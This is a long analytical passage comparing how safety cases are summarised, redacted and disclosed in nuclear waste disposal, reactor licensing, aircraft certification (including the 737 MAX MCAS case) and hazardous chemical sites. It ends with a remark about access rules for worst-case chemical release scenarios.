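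The advice is sensible, and Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint about the "thud factor" of military safety cases, but the evidence for it is limited. The contributors filled in a standard table of questions about past efforts at communication, including whether the audience had understood the message, and several answered "generally yes" based on feedback. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed American repository for high-level waste, surveys suggested that over 80% of visitors left the tours with a more positive view of the project. Those surveys measured approval, and a visitor may well like a project more after a friendly tour without being able to name any uncertainty in its safety case.

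The Swedish company SKB plans to bury spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, deep in the rock at Forsmark. *Building Confidence in the Face of Uncertainty*, the NEA's record of a May 2022 workshop, includes SKB's account of the three versions of its safety case: a main report of about 1,000 pages, a technical summary of about 50 and a less technical description of about 10. SKB publishes the two longer versions in Swedish and English, and the shortest generally only in Swedish, which suits the people who live near the site.

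During licensing, a Swedish court asked the regulator, SSM, to list all the uncertainties in the safety case and explain how SKB and SSM were dealing with each one and why the process could continue despite them. SSM supplied the list. Annika Bratt of SSM told the workshop that it had helped show how each uncertainty was managed, but that its length may have made people perceive more uncertainty.

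Her remark was an impression, and a regulator that has recommended going ahead may tend to think that people worry too much. Opponents of the repository could reply that the list was long because there was a lot left to find out. The court also had a good reason to ask for the list, since a complete one lets an outsider check whether the summary has left anything out. But a bare list doesn't show how much each item matters. Lucy Bailey, of the British organisation Nuclear Waste Services, described some ways a safety case can handle an uncertainty. One is to show that it is irrelevant because other processes control safety. Another is to assume the worst plausible value and show that the repository is still safe. Suppose 190 of the 200 entries on a list fall into those two groups. A reader who doesn't know this will see 200 unanswered questions instead of concentrating on the other ten. The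 summary therefore has to sort the uncertainties by how much they affect the conclusion, and the full list has to be available to anyone who doubts the sorting.

Some local readers may not want to read in that much detail. SKB's Allan Hedin reported that focus groups in the municipalities often spend a lot of time on the company's reports, but generally see SSM as responsible for the deeper and more critical review. One aim of the workshop was to learn how far local people want to understand a safety case themselves and how far they can trust an independent assessment. For readers who rely on the independent assessment, the most useful part of a summary is a clear account of who reviewed the case and what they objected to.

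### A regulator that wrote the upper levels

Britain's low-level waste repository in Cumbria has operated since 1959. Its operator submitted an environmental safety case in 2002, but the regulator found inadequacies in it and so limited the 2006 permit to one area of the site. The operator applied again with a new case in 2011. This time the Environment Agency, which had to decide on the application, wrote much of the short material for the public itself.

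According to the Agency's account in the 2017 NEA report, its staff published two- to four-page briefs on the review's progress and the issues that arose. They held two full-day drop-in sessions near the site, and a technical seminar soon after the application arrived. A consultation website held all the application documents, and the Agency's own site linked to the operator's, where anyone could read the environmental safety case. Members of the public could see one another's comments unless the writer had asked for privacy, and the Agency responded to every comment in its decision document.

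This came close to the NEA's advice. A resident could start with a two-page brief and, if something in it seemed doubtful, carry on to the case itself. As the regulator, the Agency also had less reason than the operator to make the site sound safe, although one message it wanted to convey was that it would permit nothing unsafe. But the briefs summarised the Agency's review rather than the top level of the operator's argument, and nobody had the duty to reconcile the two if they differed in emphasis. The Agency judged from feedback that people had generally understood, but it also found that some of the technical information was too detailed for some uses, and that people can easily misinterpret or misquote even carefully written messages.

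### Power stations: levels for reading and levels for changing

In power-station cases the levels mainly serve engineers and inspectors. British operators commonly put a summary document at the top, which states the main claims and cites supporting reports on subjects such as fuel, cooling or fire. Below those are detailed calculations and test records. The summary also has to explain why the station as a whole is safe, because each supporting report covers only its own subject.

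The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided the information in certified reactor designs, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, into two tiers for a different purpose, which was to control how hard each part would be to change. Tier 1 holds the principal design descriptions, along with the inspections and tests that show whether a finished plant conforms to them. Tier 2 holds the much longer detail from which Tier 1 is derived. A company that builds the plant needs the Commission's permission to depart from Tier 1. It can change most of Tier 2 without permission, but it has to check each change against set criteria, including whether the change affects Tier 1.

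Suppose an engineer wants to replace a valve with a similar model. Tier 2 contains the valve's details, and Tier 1 describes the cooling system's function. The rules require the engineer to establish first that the system will still do what Tier 1 describes, which makes upward traceability compulsory.

Deciding what belongs in Tier 1 is difficult. If regulators include too much, builders have to wait for permission to make trivial changes, but if they include too little, builders can alter things the regulators care about without telling them in advance. The Commission dealt with some borderline cases by requiring approval for any change to certain Tier 2 details. Tier 1 is shorter than Tier 2, but it was written to bind builders, and its list of design commitments explains little to members of the public who live nearby.

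### When a lower level changes

The Dessel licence requires NIRAS to keep the safety report correct and up to date. Elise Vermariën, one of the agency's experts, calls it a living document. The version that FANC approved before construction incorporates studies done between the 2019 application and the 2023 licence, new regulations on surface disposal, and the detailed specifications for building the facility. Its authors also worked to make the chapters more consistent. In June 2026 there were approved changes that NIRAS had not yet merged into the report but planned to merge later that year. Until then, engineers have to consult those changes as well as the report.

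That duty covers the safety report, but it may apply less strongly to the levels above it. In *Summary of the safety report for the near surface repository*, Vermariën and Weetjens (2019) give the reasoning meant to show that the repository is feasible, robust and safe, but state that their summary is "extraneous to the safety case as such". Such a disclaimer makes legal sense, because no one should be able to hold the agency to a simplified sentence when the full report is more exact. But a summary outside the case can go out of date without putting the case in breach of any requirement. This one dates from August 2019, so it can't reflect the later studies unless someone revises it.

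In 2019 NIRAS also issued two other texts that it has to keep in agreement with the rest. *An integrated project for the surface disposal in Dessel* is a non-technical summary of the draft environmental assessment, and *General Data required under Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty* is a report for the European Commission. A change to the foundation might affect both, as well as the brochure and the local newspaper. Under the American rules, an engineer would have to check Tier 1 before making such a change. A waste agency could adopt the same habit with little effort by keeping a list of the sentences in its public texts that depend on each main claim.

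An unexpected event can make a public account out of date much faster than a design change can. In February 2014 radioactive material escaped underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American military waste repository in New Mexico. The Department of Energy, which runs the site, said nothing for a few days, which caused widespread outrage. The public first heard of the release from a state university's independent monitoring organisation. The 2017 NEA report concludes that an operator should acknowledge an event quickly and admit that it doesn't yet know exactly what happened.

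### When a reader cannot go further down

In October 2010 MONA's members heard a NIRAS engineer explain how earthquakes might affect the repository. The following year Vanneste (2011), in *Veiligheidsrapport*, set out a 70-page analysis of the probability of earthquake loads on it. A member who wanted to compare the two would find the analysis listed on a Belgian scientific publications server, but with the file marked "Restricted". NIRAS might well supply a copy on request, and the restriction may be routine for the archive, but a reader could not tell it from a deliberate refusal.

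The suspicion can do damage. Citizens' boards advise the US Department of Energy on its nuclear sites, and the NEA report attributes their problems mainly to information that the department withheld or seemed to withhold. The department denied withholding anything, but some participants did not believe it.

Access is also of little use to people who can't judge what they find, so the NEA report suggests giving communities money to hire their own experts. The county that would have hosted the Yucca Mountain repository went further and used federal funds to drill exploratory wells over several years, which helped establish how groundwater would flow away from the site. All the parties reviewed the quality controls on the drilling, and the county gave the developer, the regulator and everyone else involved access to its data and samples.

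## Aviation: what the maker keeps, the authority sees and the public gets

An aviation authority certifies that an airliner's design complies with hundreds of airworthiness regulations, and the manufacturer supplies evidence for each. No rule requires the manufacturer to write one safety case for the whole aircraft. Most of the evidence stays with the manufacturer, but the authority may ask to see nearly anything, so its oversight depends heavily on whether someone on its staff knows what to ask for.

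### From certification plan to flight manual

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer start by agreeing which regulations apply, and settle difficult points in issue papers. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance. Its engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and grade the effects from minor to catastrophic. They also carry out a system safety assessment to show that each failure is unlikely enough for its grade. An engineer who accepts the evidence on a regulation signs a finding of compliance. The FAA issues a type certificate once all the findings are in place, and a data sheet lists the regulations the design meets.

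| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue papers | FAA and manufacturer | FAA and manufacturer | Rarely |
| Certification plans | Manufacturer | FAA, or manufacturer's staff acting for it | No |
| Hazard and safety assessments | Manufacturer | FAA, or manufacturer's staff acting for it | No |
| Findings of compliance | FAA engineers, or manufacturer's staff acting for them | FAA | No |
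| Type certificate data sheet | FAA | Anyone | Yes |
| Airplane flight manual | Manufacturer, with FAA approval | Airlines and pilots | Not routinely |
| Flight crew operating manual | Manufacturer, without FAA approval | Airlines and pilots | Not routinely |

The table includes the manufacturer's staff because American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside government. For example, a Boeing engineer may sign a finding about a Boeing aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

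The system safety assessment is the closest of these documents to a safety case, because it connects a claim about a failure to evidence. But each assessment covers a single system. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified its flight controls. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing gave the FAA an aircraft-level list of hazards but no aircraft-level safety assessment. The reviewers heard that the authorities had agreed to leave it out, but found no separate record of the agreement.

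The data sheet is the only document the public can count on seeing, and the MAX's was misleading on an important point. It listed exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for the one requiring that trained pilots be able to use the cockpit equipment safely, so a reader would conclude that the whole aircraft complied. Boeing had applied that regulation to only part of the aircraft, and had never assessed the software at the centre of both crashes against it. As in the Belgian residents' newspaper, the public text claimed more than the file supported.

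The two manuals divide the pilots' information in a similar way. Regulations require the FAA-approved flight manual to contain all the normal and emergency procedures, but FAA guidance allowed Boeing to put most of them in the crew operating manual. Boeing could then change those procedures without review by the FAA's certification staff.

### Airborne software: three documents for the authority

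Airborne software has the clearest rules about who holds which information. Developers in most of the world follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. They first assign the software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while level D software must meet 26.

By default, the developer sends the authority only three documents:

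- The plan for software aspects of certification, written at the start, describes the software, its level and the methods the developer will use.
- The software configuration index identifies the exact versions of the code and records that make up the finished product.
- The software accomplishment summary, written at the end, explains what the developer did, where it departed from the plan and which known problems remain.

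The developer keeps the requirements, design, source code, test results, reviews and problem reports. The authority can inspect them and usually samples them at several stages of the project.

An inspector might doubt, for example, that the developer had properly tested the software's response to a faulty sensor. The accomplishment summary records only that testing is complete, but the configuration index lists the version of the test records. The inspector visits the developer, opens that version, finds the requirement for faulty sensors and follows the links from it to the code and the tests. An engineer who wants to change the code can follow the same links back to the requirement. For software, split custody can therefore serve both the regulator and the engineer, although the public sees none of these documents and has to buy the standard.

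However, DO-178C gives confidence only that software does what its requirements specify. A team can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a dangerous function if the requirements were dangerous. Engineers derive those requirements earlier, from the behaviour of the whole aircraft, using a different standard, ARP4754A. Boeing adopted ARP4754A for the MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing applied it only to the changed parts and could not trace every requirement. Boeing also kept its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separate from the requirements that relied on them, with no obvious procedure for rechecking the assumptions as the design changed.

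### How MCAS changed

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which altered how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

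Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. Its test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly at lower speeds near a stall. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, senior managers approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

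Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time. Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that. At that rate, the original limit on stabilizer movement would have stopped a single activation after just over two seconds, but the new limit let it continue for more than nine, which made the pilot's reaction time more important. Boeing already had evidence against its assumption, because one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

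The change reached some documents but not others:

| Document | What it contained about the low-speed version | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's coordination sheet | The 2.5-degree limit, and the test pilot's slow reaction | Boeing |
| Software requirements | The new low-speed values | Boeing |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Nothing | FAA |
| System safety assessment | Nothing; Boeing had stopped updating it one revision earlier | FAA, then Boeing staff acting for it |
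| Crew operating manual | Nothing; Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft | Airlines and pilots |

Boeing did not change the safety assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. Its engineers had also analysed the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings, and had already graded it as catastrophic, so they saw no need to examine milder failures after adding MCAS. In both crashes, a single sensor gave false readings and MCAS acted on them. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. On the first aircraft to crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

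The reviewers also questioned a calculation that only someone with the full assessment could have challenged. Boeing had graded one type of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the system's own failure probability to be as high as one in ten thousand. The reviewers considered this a non-standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure, which they believed was meant to help engineers choose flight tests.

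### What the FAA and the pilots knew

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had mentioned the system to the FAA many times, described it as new, and explained that it now worked at low speeds. FAA personnel also saw the expanded version operate during certification flights. The committee's staff accept that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS and that some of its communications covered the expanded version.

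The documents were much less informative. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from Boeing's submissions how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the details and assumptions stayed in Boeing's coordination sheets. A briefing or a test flight can make an engineer aware of a system, but it doesn't let the engineer check the reasoning about what happens when the system fails.

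Pilots knew even less. On the morning the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the crew operating manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it either. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of MCAS.

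On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November about how crews should respond to a similar fault, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on the same subject the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. By then the airlines had a description of MCAS, so its absence from the manual can't fully explain the second accident. The system still relied on a single sensor and could still activate repeatedly.

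### Fragmentation, delegation and commercial pressure

Information about MCAS was fragmented, which made it hard for anyone at the FAA to see the danger. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of an older aircraft, under a rule focused on each change and the areas it affects. It revised existing documents, which left the description of MCAS scattered among them. Because the sensors had not changed, the process did not require anyone to reassess them, although MCAS had given them a far more dangerous role. Separate groups at the FAA heard about different parts of the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists who knew about the whole system would probably have demanded an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way.

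The FAA delegated to Boeing the review of documents it had intended to review itself, which fragmentation doesn't explain. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91. It had kept approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated the first in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

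The reviewers thought closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design, though they did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. Their view is plausible, but the FAA's own draft review after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment. Even if FAA engineers had kept the document instead of delegating it, they would still have had to discover that it was out of date.

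Commercial pressure affected what Boeing wrote. One of the main goals of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An entry in Boeing's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The employees decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A Boeing engineer whose job was to represent the FAA's interests approved the plan.

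Committee staff found the description technically accurate, which is partly why it worked. A reviewer could have confirmed it was true and still not realised that MCAS needed special attention. The staff could not determine whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate or due to poor judgement. They worked for the committee's Democratic majority, so their harsher conclusions may warrant some caution. But the evidence about the 2013 meeting comes from Boeing's records, and the international reviewers independently found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did the FAA's work. Those engineers also had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA.

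A single complete file would have helped with fragmentation but not with these pressures, since the same company would have written it. Boeing's delegated engineers already had far better access to the records than the FAA did, and some of them asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could disrupt MCAS. The following June, an adviser to the delegated engineers asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. When the chief project engineer approved the design, even he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

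The MAX therefore failed the engineer's test as well as the regulator's. An engineer with an up-to-date safety assessment could have looked up what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor. Someone independent also had to read the assessment. Boeing's engineers had access but worked for the applicant, while the FAA's independent engineers saw too little. Access and independence were similarly split in the Nimrod case, where the supposedly independent adviser never opened the reports.

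American accident investigators concentrated on the assumption about pilots. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board issued recommendations that Insurance Journal (2019) summarised as a call for better flight testing of systems like MCAS. The board wanted manufacturers to consider all the alarms that a fault might set off when they estimate how pilots will react. This would have improved the content of Boeing's assessment, whether or not the company shared it. In 2020, Congress addressed a separate problem, the lack of any requirement to send the FAA the 2012 simulator result.

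### The duty to disclose since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Any company that holds or applies for a type certificate for an airliner must now give safety-critical information to the FAA itself, even if the FAA has delegated the certification work. This includes:

- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilots;
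- any failure that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic effects;
- any handling problem that breaches the regulations unless software corrects it;
- the system safety assessments for systems of these kinds.

The company must also report new findings and design changes that would materially alter what it has submitted. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces civil penalties. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe any system that can act without the pilots and explain what to do if it fails. Under another provision, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour.

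Every item on the list would have applied to MCAS. Boeing would have had to submit the safety assessment, report the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and disclose that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic. The rule on manuals would have prevented the FAA from agreeing to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

The duty remains in American law in 2026, as section 44704(e) of title 49 of the United States Code. Congress has relaxed other parts of the act. In December 2022 it allowed Boeing to seek certification of two more MAX models without the modern crew-alerting system that the act would have required, provided Boeing made other safety improvements.

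Disclosure mostly helps the regulator. The FAA still needs enough specialists to read the submissions, and a company can meet its duty to disclose by sending many separate documents that nobody has joined into one argument. The duty also doesn't give the public a right to see the submissions. Outsiders only learned how the MAX's documents had failed because the crashes led to investigations. In one of these, the House committee collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

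### Air traffic control: safety cases that outsiders can read

Air traffic organisations do write explicit safety cases. Under European Union rules, an air traffic service provider that wants to change its equipment or procedures must produce a complete, documented and valid argument that the change will meet, and continue to meet, its safety criteria. The provider notifies its national authority, which chooses the arguments it will review based on risk. An inspector therefore starts with the reasoning about the whole change, whereas the FAA's engineers had to assemble the reasoning about MCAS from separate files.

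Some of these cases are public. In 2001 Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, published the safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet at altitudes between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. One of its safety targets was no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation. The change took effect in January 2002, and Eurocontrol later produced a second case that drew on operating experience.

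Publication was probably easier for Eurocontrol than it would be for Boeing. Eurocontrol had no competitor to protect its methods from, and it needed dozens of countries and many airlines to carry out the same change on the same night. They all had to know what they must do for the argument to hold. The result was close to a single published text for engineers and regulators. Passengers could read it too, but Eurocontrol wrote it for specialists, and publishing it did not show that anyone else could understand it.

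Even this argument relied on evidence that outsiders could not inspect. Aircraft had to hold their altitude accurately enough to fly 1,000 feet apart, so each type needed an airworthiness approval for its altitude equipment. Manufacturers supplied the data through the ordinary certification process and shared most of it only with the authorities.

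## Publishing a safety case with parts removed: reactors and hazardous sites

A redacted safety case gives the public the same text that the authority read, minus the removed passages. This avoids one fault of the brochures and data sheets described earlier, which turned cautious claims into confident ones. A resident of Dessel who opened a redacted safety report would find the engineers' own wording about groundwater, including its conditions.

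The resident would also have to read a text written for specialists. The NEA expects the material behind a repository's safety case to be "massive and unintelligible" to typical stakeholders, and removing passages shortens it only slightly. The resident also depends on whoever chose what to remove, so it matters who asks for a redaction, who checks the request and whether the published text shows where passages were removed.

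### How an American reactor company asks for secrecy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats documents about reactor licences as public unless there is a good reason to withhold them. A company that wants to protect its commercial secrets has to follow a set procedure, which eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, the online text of section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations, sets out in detail:

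1. The company marks the pages when it submits the document and writes the ground for withholding, such as a trade secret, beside each passage. The NRC has no duty to look for secrets in unmarked documents and may publish them.
2. The owner of the information supplies an affidavit, a sworn statement that identifies each passage and describes the specific harm that disclosure would do. A senior manager who has the job of reviewing such information must sign it. If a power company submits a fuel supplier's data, the supplier signs.
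3. The NRC decides whether the information is really confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept it secret, whether companies normally do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already available in public sources.
4. If the information is confidential, the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the decision. It can publish a genuine trade secret if the public's claim is stronger.
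5. The NRC tells the company the result. If it refuses the request, it gives its reasons and the date on which it will release the document.

The affidavit discourages companies from marking everything "proprietary" out of habit, since a named manager has to swear that disclosure would cause harm. The procedure mainly covers commercial information. The NRC separately protects a plant's physical security arrangements, and its *Protection of Sensitive Information* also lists medical records among the information the agency withholds in reactor applications.

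Section 2.390 does not itself require the company to write a public, or non-proprietary, version, but the NRC recommends one and often requires it, according to GAIN (2021), an American government initiative that helps developers of new reactors. GAIN also told developers that they must put brackets around the confidential passages. The non-proprietary version usually keeps the brackets and leaves them empty, so the reader can see where something is missing. For environmental documents, NRC's *Proprietary information* asks for a non-proprietary summary that describes the general content of whatever the company wants withheld.

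Suppose a report says the hottest fuel rod would reach 1,050°C in a certain accident, and the limit is 1,204°C. The company removes the first figure from the public version because a competitor could use it to learn something about the company's fuel. The public version then says the rod would reach [ ]°C, which is below the limit of 1,204°C. A member of the public can follow the claim and see what kind of evidence supports it, but can't tell whether the margin is 154 degrees or 4. An NRC inspector has the figure and can challenge it.

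The NRC may let its contractors, other government officials and the parties to a licensing hearing inspect withheld information if they agree to protect it. A residents' group that is a party to the hearing could therefore have its own engineer check the margin, although the engineer could not publish the number. For a technical claim, the engineer's check is probably more useful to the residents than the figure itself, because most of them could not judge whether 154 degrees was enough.

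The procedure can make a safety argument hard to follow in two ways. The NRC considers each request to withhold, but the rule does not require anyone to check that what is left still makes sense. Ten justified redactions could remove the evidence for one claim and leave another untouched. The rule also requires companies to put confidential information in a separate document as far as possible. That makes publication easier but separates evidence from the claims it supports, as Boeing's coordination sheets did. A reactor company can avoid this separation in its own records by keeping a master case and producing the divided version only for release.

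### Reactor designs on the company's own website

In Britain, a reactor company can have its design assessed before anyone has chosen a site. The government asked for such assessments in 2006, and the regulators responded with the Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, while the Environment Agency and, for Wales, Natural Resources Wales examine environmental effects.

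The company publishes the public version itself, leaving out commercially confidential or security-sensitive material. According to ONR's *Get involved*, the regulators encourage it to put detailed design information on its website and update it as the assessment goes on. Anyone may comment, either to the company or through the regulators' joint office, and the company must respond. The regulators can see the comments and responses and consider them in their assessments.

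The requirement to respond makes redactions easier to accept. A reader who finds a gap in the American example can only guess at the missing temperature. In the British process, the reader can ask the company how large the margin is, and an ONR inspector who knows the answer can see whether the company replied honestly. Few people will ask, but one expert's question helps everyone who reads the reply.

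In 2014 the regulators commissioned a public dialogue to find out how to involve people who would never read a design report. They were assessing Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which the company intended to build in South Gloucestershire and Anglesey. The dialogue cost £112,840, according to Participedia, a public database of such projects.

The dialogue began with an online survey of 401 people in England and Wales. Some 65% said they knew virtually nothing or nothing at all about nuclear regulation. Only 29% largely or completely trusted ONR, but most of the others partly trusted it or didn't know. People most wanted to hear about safety (82%), radioactive waste (78%) and the effects of radioactive discharges (76%). Asked how they would like to be involved, 47% chose a website that explains the assessment, 17% said they would attend meetings, and 25% were not really interested.

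Workshops followed in early 2015 with 22 people in Cheltenham and 19 in Bangor, and then in Crewe with 18 people drawn from both groups. The recruiters excluded anyone who worked in the nuclear industry or belonged to a campaign for or against it. Participants heard presentations by the regulators and then went through leaflets, websites, a consultation document and its summary. They found much of this material dense, technical and unengaging.

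Their requests were mostly about explanation:

- They wanted to know why the regulators were asking them now and whether their views would make any difference.
- They wanted everyday comparisons, such as the pressure cooker that one presenter had used to explain a reactor.
- They wanted to hear what had gone wrong in the past, for example at Chernobyl, and what people now do to prevent it.
- They wanted the regulators to drop the abbreviations, including the name "GDA", and to write plainly in both English and Welsh.
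- They suggested releasing information a little at a time, and making it interactive and even funny. Somebody proposed poetry.

None of these requests was for fewer redactions, but that may only be because the participants were reading leaflets and consultation papers, which have no empty brackets marking removed text. The request to hear about Chernobyl is more informative, because it suggests that an honest account of failure can give people confidence, though a company may be tempted to leave it out of a public text.

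The participants also found it easier to discuss a particular place than a reactor in general. Whitton, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Dialogue Pilot (2015)*, identify this tension between a national process and local priorities as their main finding. They also noticed that people preferred to take part online but agreed that meeting face to face was important for building trust. Two of the reviewers had been involved in the project, one as its leader at the Environment Agency and the other as a member of its oversight group, but they criticise the project's own design, which is hard to attribute to loyalty. UKERC's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) for new nuclear pilot* lists similar concerns among the participants, including waste, local health and long-term environmental effects.

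The dialogue recorded what people liked but did not test what they understood. No one asked the 18 people in Crewe to read a page of the safety case and say what it claimed and what was uncertain. The project also made less progress than planned on developing and trying out new materials. Its results did lead to better web content, including a diagram showing where the assessment fits in the process of building a power station.

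When the regulators later consulted the public on the same reactor, evaluators interviewed five people who had attended drop-in events at Thornbury and 12 people involved in the process at the three regulators. The Environment Agency's *Evaluation of consultation on GDA of Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR* reports a "partial disconnect" over the purpose of the assessment and advises keeping the purpose and timing of public engagement under review. The workshop participants had made much the same point when they asked why anyone wanted their opinion at that stage.

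### Chemical plants in Europe: the report, or something in its place

The European Union gives neighbours of dangerous chemical sites a right to ask for the safety report. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, requires this report from "upper-tier" sites, which hold the larger quantities of dangerous substances. The report must demonstrate that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them, so it is a safety case under another name. The European Commission counted 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022. About 43% were upper-tier, which would make roughly 4,750 safety reports.

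Article 14 of the EU's Seveso III Directive requires that everyone likely to be affected by a major accident at an upper-tier site regularly receive, without asking, clear information about the safety measures and what to do. Schools, hospitals and neighbouring hazardous sites must receive it too, at least every five years. Basic information about every site must also be permanently available online. The safety report and the list of dangerous substances are available only on request.

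Article 22 allows parts of the report to stay confidential. The operator can ask the authority not to disclose them, on grounds taken from the EU's 2003 directive on environmental information, such as public security or commercial confidentiality, and the authority decides. The authority can also withhold parts on its own initiative, which makes sense for security because an operator may not know what an attacker would find useful. The operator then supplies an amended report without those parts. Under the 2003 directive, an authority that refuses all or part of a request for information must tell the applicant why.

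So far this resembles the American procedure, without the sworn statement. But Article 14 allows the amended report to be a non-technical summary. An operator with a 900-page report could remove 12 pages and release the other 888, or it could release only a ten-page summary. A neighbour could follow most of the argument in its original wording from the 888 pages, but would have no way to compare the summary with the full report.

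At a minimum, the directive requires the amended report to include only general information on the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on people and the environment. The report need not include the measures that prevent those accidents, although demonstrating them is a main purpose of the full report. An operator could meet the minimum by explaining that the site stores chlorine and that a leak could harm people within two kilometres. Neighbours would not learn from this report why the authority considers the site safe enough. A good authority would presumably ask for more, and the information sent to households has to cover safety measures as well.

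A better rule would let the operator summarise only the parts it has good reason to withhold, and require it to publish the rest as written. The NRC already asks for something similar in environmental documents.

### Worst-case scenarios in American reading rooms

American chemical sites write risk management plans for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that summarise how they prevent and prepare for accidents. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, with estimates of how far a release could spread and how many people live within that distance. These figures are useful to neighbours and fire brigades, but they could also help a terrorist choose a target.

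In 1999, before the EPA could put the scenarios online, Congress stepped in and restricted access to them. The Justice Department assessed the danger the following April, and the government issued its rule on public access on 4 August 2000, according to a chronology by EDGI, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that campaigns for the public's right to environmental information. The rule still applied in August 2026. eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* sets out several routes to the scenarios:

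| Route | What a person can learn | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Online database | Assumptions behind the scenario, such as wind speed, terrain and safety equipment | Only ten listed types of data may appear |
| Address search | Whether an address might be inside the danger zone of one or more sites | None |
| Federal reading room | The full scenarios, on paper, for any ten sites a month and for all sites that could affect the person's own area | Photo identification, or proof of where the person lives or works; no copying |
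| Local officials | Facts from the scenarios, or a look at the paper copy | The officials decide; they may not pass on the facts in the plan's own format |

The government must keep at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Visitors may take notes, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, but many rooms need several days' notice to have the papers printed and delivered, and some states have no reading room.

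The facts themselves are not secret, as the last row of the table shows. A local official may tell a resident, even in a letter, how far a chlorine cloud could travel. The rule makes it hard to assemble the figures for thousands of sites and rank them. A monthly limit therefore hinders a terrorist, who gains most from comparing all the sites, far more than a neighbour, who needs to know about only two or three plants. The arrangement would work badly for a hazard that fits in a few lines of notes, such as a method of getting past an AI model's safeguards, because one visit would be enough to copy it down.

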